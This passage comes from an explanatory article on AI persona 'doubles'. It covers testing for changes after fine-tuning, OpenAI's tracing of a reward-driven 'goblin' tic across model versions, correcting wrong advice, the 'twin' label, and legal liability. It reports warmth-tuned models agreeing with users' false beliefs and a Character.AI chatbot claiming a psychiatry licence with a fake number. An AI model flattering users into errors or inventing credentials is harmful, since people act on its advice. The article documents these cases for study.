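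A new round of fine-tuning is the easiest change to test when the supplier uses LoRA, because the supplier can simply reload the previous small matrices. But exam questions alone may not reveal the damage. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. Training on the teacher's most affectionate messages might likewise make her double agree with a wrong figure that the nephew suggests, without changing its score on the supplier's tax questions.

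Two changes can also cause a rise together. For example, the new model may follow retrieved passages more closely than the old one did, so the lecture notes matter only with the new model. The supplier would find this by testing all four combinations of old and new model with old and new store. If no combination reproduces the rise, chance or an unrecorded change may have caused it.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

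OpenAI accidentally trained a fondness for goblins into its models, a well-documented case of a trait spreading from one persona through a deployed product. The case involves style rather than expertise, and the detailed account comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. By March 2026, with GPT-5.4, some users complained that goblins appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

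OpenAI then looked at which personality settings the mentions came from. One setting, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that described a playful, wise mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Response for response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This showed where the habit was concentrated but not what caused it, because a prompt that asks for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins even without special training.

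The researchers then examined the reinforcement learning by comparing how each reward signal scored outputs for the same task with and without a creature word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

They also counted mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might double from 8 to 16 per thousand answers with the prompt, and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it. If the prompt alone had caused the increase, the rate without it would have stayed flat.

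The habit then grew stronger because OpenAI fine-tunes models partly on answers that earlier models wrote. Some rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became training examples, and a later model could learn the word from those examples alone. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that brought out the most goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the habit was already in the training data. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the system prompt.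 Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the published prompt forbids all six creatures by name.

The parallel rise in the two rates is good evidence that the habit spread. The evidence that this particular reward caused the habit is a little weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without that reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test closer to this, in which a trait passed into a model through a judge's scores. In two of the settings studied, the trait no longer passed when the researchers removed only the part of the scores that differed between judges, which was a few per cent of the variation in the reward. A supplier that trains a double on a judge's scores should therefore suspect the judge too, even if the training text looks clean.

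Most of OpenAI's methods would also work for a double. The supplier can split its cases by persona, subject and version. It can also save copies of the model during training and ask each copy the tax questions, with and without the prompt that names the teacher. A score that is high from the start points to an inherited skill, while one that rises both with and without the prompt suggests that training changed the model beyond the persona. A similar feedback loop could also occur. If the supplier trains other customers' doubles on conversations from the chief executive's double, his confidence about employment law could appear in the music teacher's double.

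Searching the training data is less useful for tracing a skill than for tracing a word. A search for "goblin" finds every use of the word, but a search for "capital gains" finds only text about the subject, and an inherited skill needs no such text in the fine-tuning data. A skill is also harder to monitor. OpenAI could count a word in every response, whatever the question, without a judge or marking errors. Tax skill appears only when someone asks about tax, it has no fixed wording, and somebody has to compare the answer with both the law and the profile. Even the creature words took some reading, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

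### Containing the problem and correcting answers

The supplier should limit the harm before it has a full explanation. It can immediately start answering questions on the affected subjects with a fixed reply or passing them to a person. Mark Thomas's double works a little like this, since it has to pass any decision beyond its authority to a human. He told IT Brew that the guardrails took five weeks to build. It's therefore better to have the fixed reply ready before an alarm.

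If the comparisons point to a new version, the supplier can restore the earlier one and rerun the probe questions. It should restore the model, prompt and settings together, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Rolling back the memory would delete whatever the family has told the double since, so removing only the offending passages is usually better. These steps don't help with an inherited skill, such as doing the nephew's tax, because the earlier version had it too. For that, the supplier would need the longer-term limits on what the double shows.

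The supplier should then search its log by subject for answers users have already received and ask a professional to check them, starting with those that someone may act on soon. If the double told the nephew that he owes tax on $230,000, he may have overpaid and may still be able to amend his return. If it gave him the correct $10,000, the supplier should still tell him that the figure didn't come from his aunt's knowledge. A supplier that deletes messages to protect privacy may no longer know whom to tell, and would then have to write to everyone. It can avoid this by keeping each user's contact details, with the subject and date, for a few months.

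A correction also has to reach the people who heard the answer, who may not be the ones who asked. IT Brew reports that Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, used his double in part of the bank's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. A notice in a chat window would not reach investors who heard a mistake on such a call but had never typed a question.

The supplier should tell the imitated person early. A chief executive, for example, needs to know what his double told his staff. The teacher can say whether she knew the rule. If she did, the fault may lie in her profile. She should also be able to have the double suspended.

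### Whether to call it a twin

The notice to the nephew has to identify what he was talking to, and "your aunt's digital twin" would be a poor description. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the term to engineering, where a digital twin is a virtual model that receives a continuous stream of data from a physical system. A car dashboard that updates from sensors meets that definition. An exact but static 3D model doesn't, and neither does the teacher's double, which describes her as she was on a cut-off date.

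Annoni and colleagues also consider three looser meanings and conclude that current systems satisfy none of them. The least demanding requires only that the system's answers resemble the person's closely enough that people who know the person can't reliably tell them apart. The next also requires access to the information that makes up the person's identity, and consistent behaviour across work, family and social life. The most demanding adds conscious experience like the person's own.

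The model may fill gaps in the personal data with general knowledge. If a double of the philosopher Derek Parfit had no record of his favourite place to take photographs, it might guess a plausible one. A user who thinks of the system as Parfit's twin is more likely to take the guess as Parfit's own answer.

The argument is weaker for the least demanding meaning of "twin", where it relies mainly on one experiment. In that experiment, experts and blog readers could largely distinguish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his writing. The friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' study had much more trouble, though they were chatting about baby elephants, not philosophy. Annoni and colleagues didn't test whether the word "twin" makes users more trusting, and they call for research on how users react to different labels. They discuss alternatives such as "role-playing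 system" without settling on one. For the family, "an AI that imitates your aunt's writing but also shows expertise she doesn't have" is a clumsy label, but it gives the nephew the information he needs.

### Who answers for wrong advice

The label may matter legally too, because people who sue over wrong advice often have to show that relying on it was reasonable. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia, shows how such a claim can work against a company with a chatbot. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page of the same website, they couldn't claim after travelling.

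To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline relied on contract terms it never produced.

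The ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, and the chatbot wasn't imitating anyone. Its reasoning applies most easily to a company that offers customers an executive's double. The duty of care came from a commercial relationship, which the nephew doesn't have with his family, although he might argue he has one with the supplier. The ruling doesn't address whether an imitated person is liable. A claim against the teacher looks weak because she wrote none of the answers, but one against an influencer who promotes a double and earns money from its advice looks stronger. If the nephew got the correct $10,000, he has lost nothing and has no claim of this kind.

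Professional-licence rules can apply even when nobody has lost anything. California bars unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health-care licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in operation. Licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). A supplier should therefore respond at once to a single false claim of a medical licence, even if the weekly count is low.

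The law covers only health professions, so it doesn't apply to a double that claims to have been a tax attorney, though rules on legal practice or deceptive advertising might. It restricts claims of a licence, not medical knowledge, so a double that correctly explains a drug dose without implying a licence probably doesn't violate it. But a double of a real doctor might, even when it stays within what the doctor knows, because the law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. A system that answers as "Dr Lee" comes close to that. California has since gone further with AB 1979, which bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions independently, according to Holland & Knight.

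On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over "Emilie", a chatbot that a user had created and described as a doctor of psychiatry. According to Michigan Public (2026), the state alleges that Emilie told an investigator it had a Pennsylvania licence and gave a fake licence number. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on an older statute that lets the board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in August. A company offering a double of a real person would have more trouble arguing that the character is fictional,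 since the double's selling point is that the person exists.

New York is considering a broader rule. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) explains that the original bill, S7263, would have barred chatbots from giving any substantive advice that only licensed professionals, such as lawyers, doctors and engineers, may give, whether or not the chatbots claimed a licence. This could cover off-profile competence as well as false expertise. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

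The amended bill isn't law, and accounts of its progress conflict. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* reports that it passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as pending in a Senate committee since 5 June. According to Mondaq, the amended version drops users' right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators also couldn't escape liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, so a label such as "General AI answer, not from your aunt" might not protect a supplier in New York.
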